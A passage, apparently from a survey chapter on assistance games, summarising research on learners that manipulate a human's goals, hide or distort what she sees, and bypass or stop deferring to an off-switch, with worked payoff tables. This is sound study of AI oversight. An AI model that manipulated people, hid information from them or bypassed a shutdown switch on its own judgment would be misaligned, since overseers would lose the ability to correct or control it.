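| Takes each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal exploration (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal human had little to gain from help, and the learner's imperfect training made her slightly worse off. For three of the other four humans, help from a learner with the wrong model was worse than no help. One wrong model was fairly safe, though, since a learner trained to help the human in the first row improved the results of all four suboptimal humans.

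Humans were easier to help when their strategies revealed more about the best option. Across the strategies tested, the information in the human's first five requests had a correlation of −0.82 with the loss that remained after help. But the humans were all simulated, and the experiments don't show which strategy real people resemble.

A learner that can influence what the human experiences may also be able to influence what she wants. The forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes a learner that can manipulate the human, for instance with propaganda or drugs, into pursuing a different goal. If the learner treats her new behaviour as evidence of what she wanted all along, it has a reason to give her whichever goal is easier to satisfy. Standard CIRL rules this out by fixing θ at the start, but a learner can't always tell from her behaviour whether it has changed her goal or only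 her mistakes. A commenter on the post suggests that the model would need to represent her internal state separately, as something the learner's actions can change.

### A human who sees only part of the situation

The human may know exactly what she wants and still give a bad order because she doesn't know the facts. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which each player sees only part of the state. They ask whether a learner that shares her goal would ever interfere with what she sees. By interference they mean choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

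Often the learner should give the human more information. In one example, the learner installs software, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. If she can't tell whether it worked, she shouldn't run the experiment, so she earns nothing. The learner therefore turns on the error log, which lets her run the experiment only when the installation worked and raises the expected reward to 0.5.

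But the learner has a reason to interfere when it knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the learner knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to hide the versions that won't work. She then picks from the shorter list without needing to know that the learner edited it.

Hiding a version removes information if the human knows nothing about the learner's reasons. If she knows that it hides exactly the versions that don't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the learner doesn't interfere, if interference is judged by its whole policy and she knows that policy. When both play optimally, the learner also never needs to take a single interfering action if it has no private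 information or can send her any message without losing any reward.

Interference can also help the learner find out what the human prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, which hardly matters to her. The learner will later have to choose for her between a graphics computer and an ordinary one, which matters a lot. If it makes one of the first two computers look like a graphics computer, her choice shows which kind she wants. They could avoid this deception by agreeing in advance on what her choices would signal, but people rarely do that, and letting her state her preference is easier.

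The remaining reason is human error. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The learner can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

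| What she reads | Difference between the settings, as she sees it | Chance of a mistake | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.86 |

The human becomes careless when she learns from the manual that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include misreading. The result comes from how the Boltzmann formula ties errors to stakes, so it is only as reliable as that formula.

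They also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human can see one of them, and the learner may be able to see the other. The learner can hide products before the human chooses. The next table, calculated from the rules of the game, gives the average value of her choice when the learner sees its number for two of the five products.

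| Products hidden | She chooses at random | She always picks the best visible number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human chooses at random, the learner should hide four products and so make the choice for her. If she chooses well, it should hide only the one that looks worst to it, because hiding more would waste what she knows. Emmons and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of humans between these extremes. In practice, a user can't easily tell helpful hiding from harmful hiding, so Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could say when they have hidden something and let users see it anyway.

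### Deferring when neither side knows everything

Partial information also changes the off-switch game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a learner has code that will delete files for the human. Only the human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the learner knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values.

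| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Even with a perfectly rational human, the best learner sometimes bypasses the switch. If the learner always defers, the human should stop it on version 1.0, where the average reward is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected reward is then 1. If the learner instead runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new, the expected reward rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

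Garber and colleagues prove that the learner can always defer if the human's observations include everything useful in its own, and never needs to defer if its own observations include everything useful in the human's. They also show that giving the human more information doesn't always make the learner defer more, using a counterexample in which the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B.

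| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the learner should always defer, and the two earn 1 on average. When she can see the whole number, the learner should run type A code without asking and defer only on type B, and their average rises to 4/3. Being asked then lets her infer that the code is type B, so she can allow it on version 1.1 and stop it on version 1.0. If the learner also asked about type A, she could no longer infer the type from being asked.

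Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the learner can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to her. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. More information or more messages can never lower the expected reward when both players respond optimally, but giving the human more information can make the outcome worse if she ignores what she could infer from the learner's decision to defer.

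So a learner that bypasses the switch may serve the human's interests better than one that defers more. But a faulty learner would bypass the switch too, so this possibility offers little reassurance to someone who can't check whether the learner's model is right.

Machines that each defer to humans on their own may stop deferring when they interact, a problem Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. If each machine expects that another might act first, waiting for approval puts it at a disadvantage, and the machines may all act without asking.
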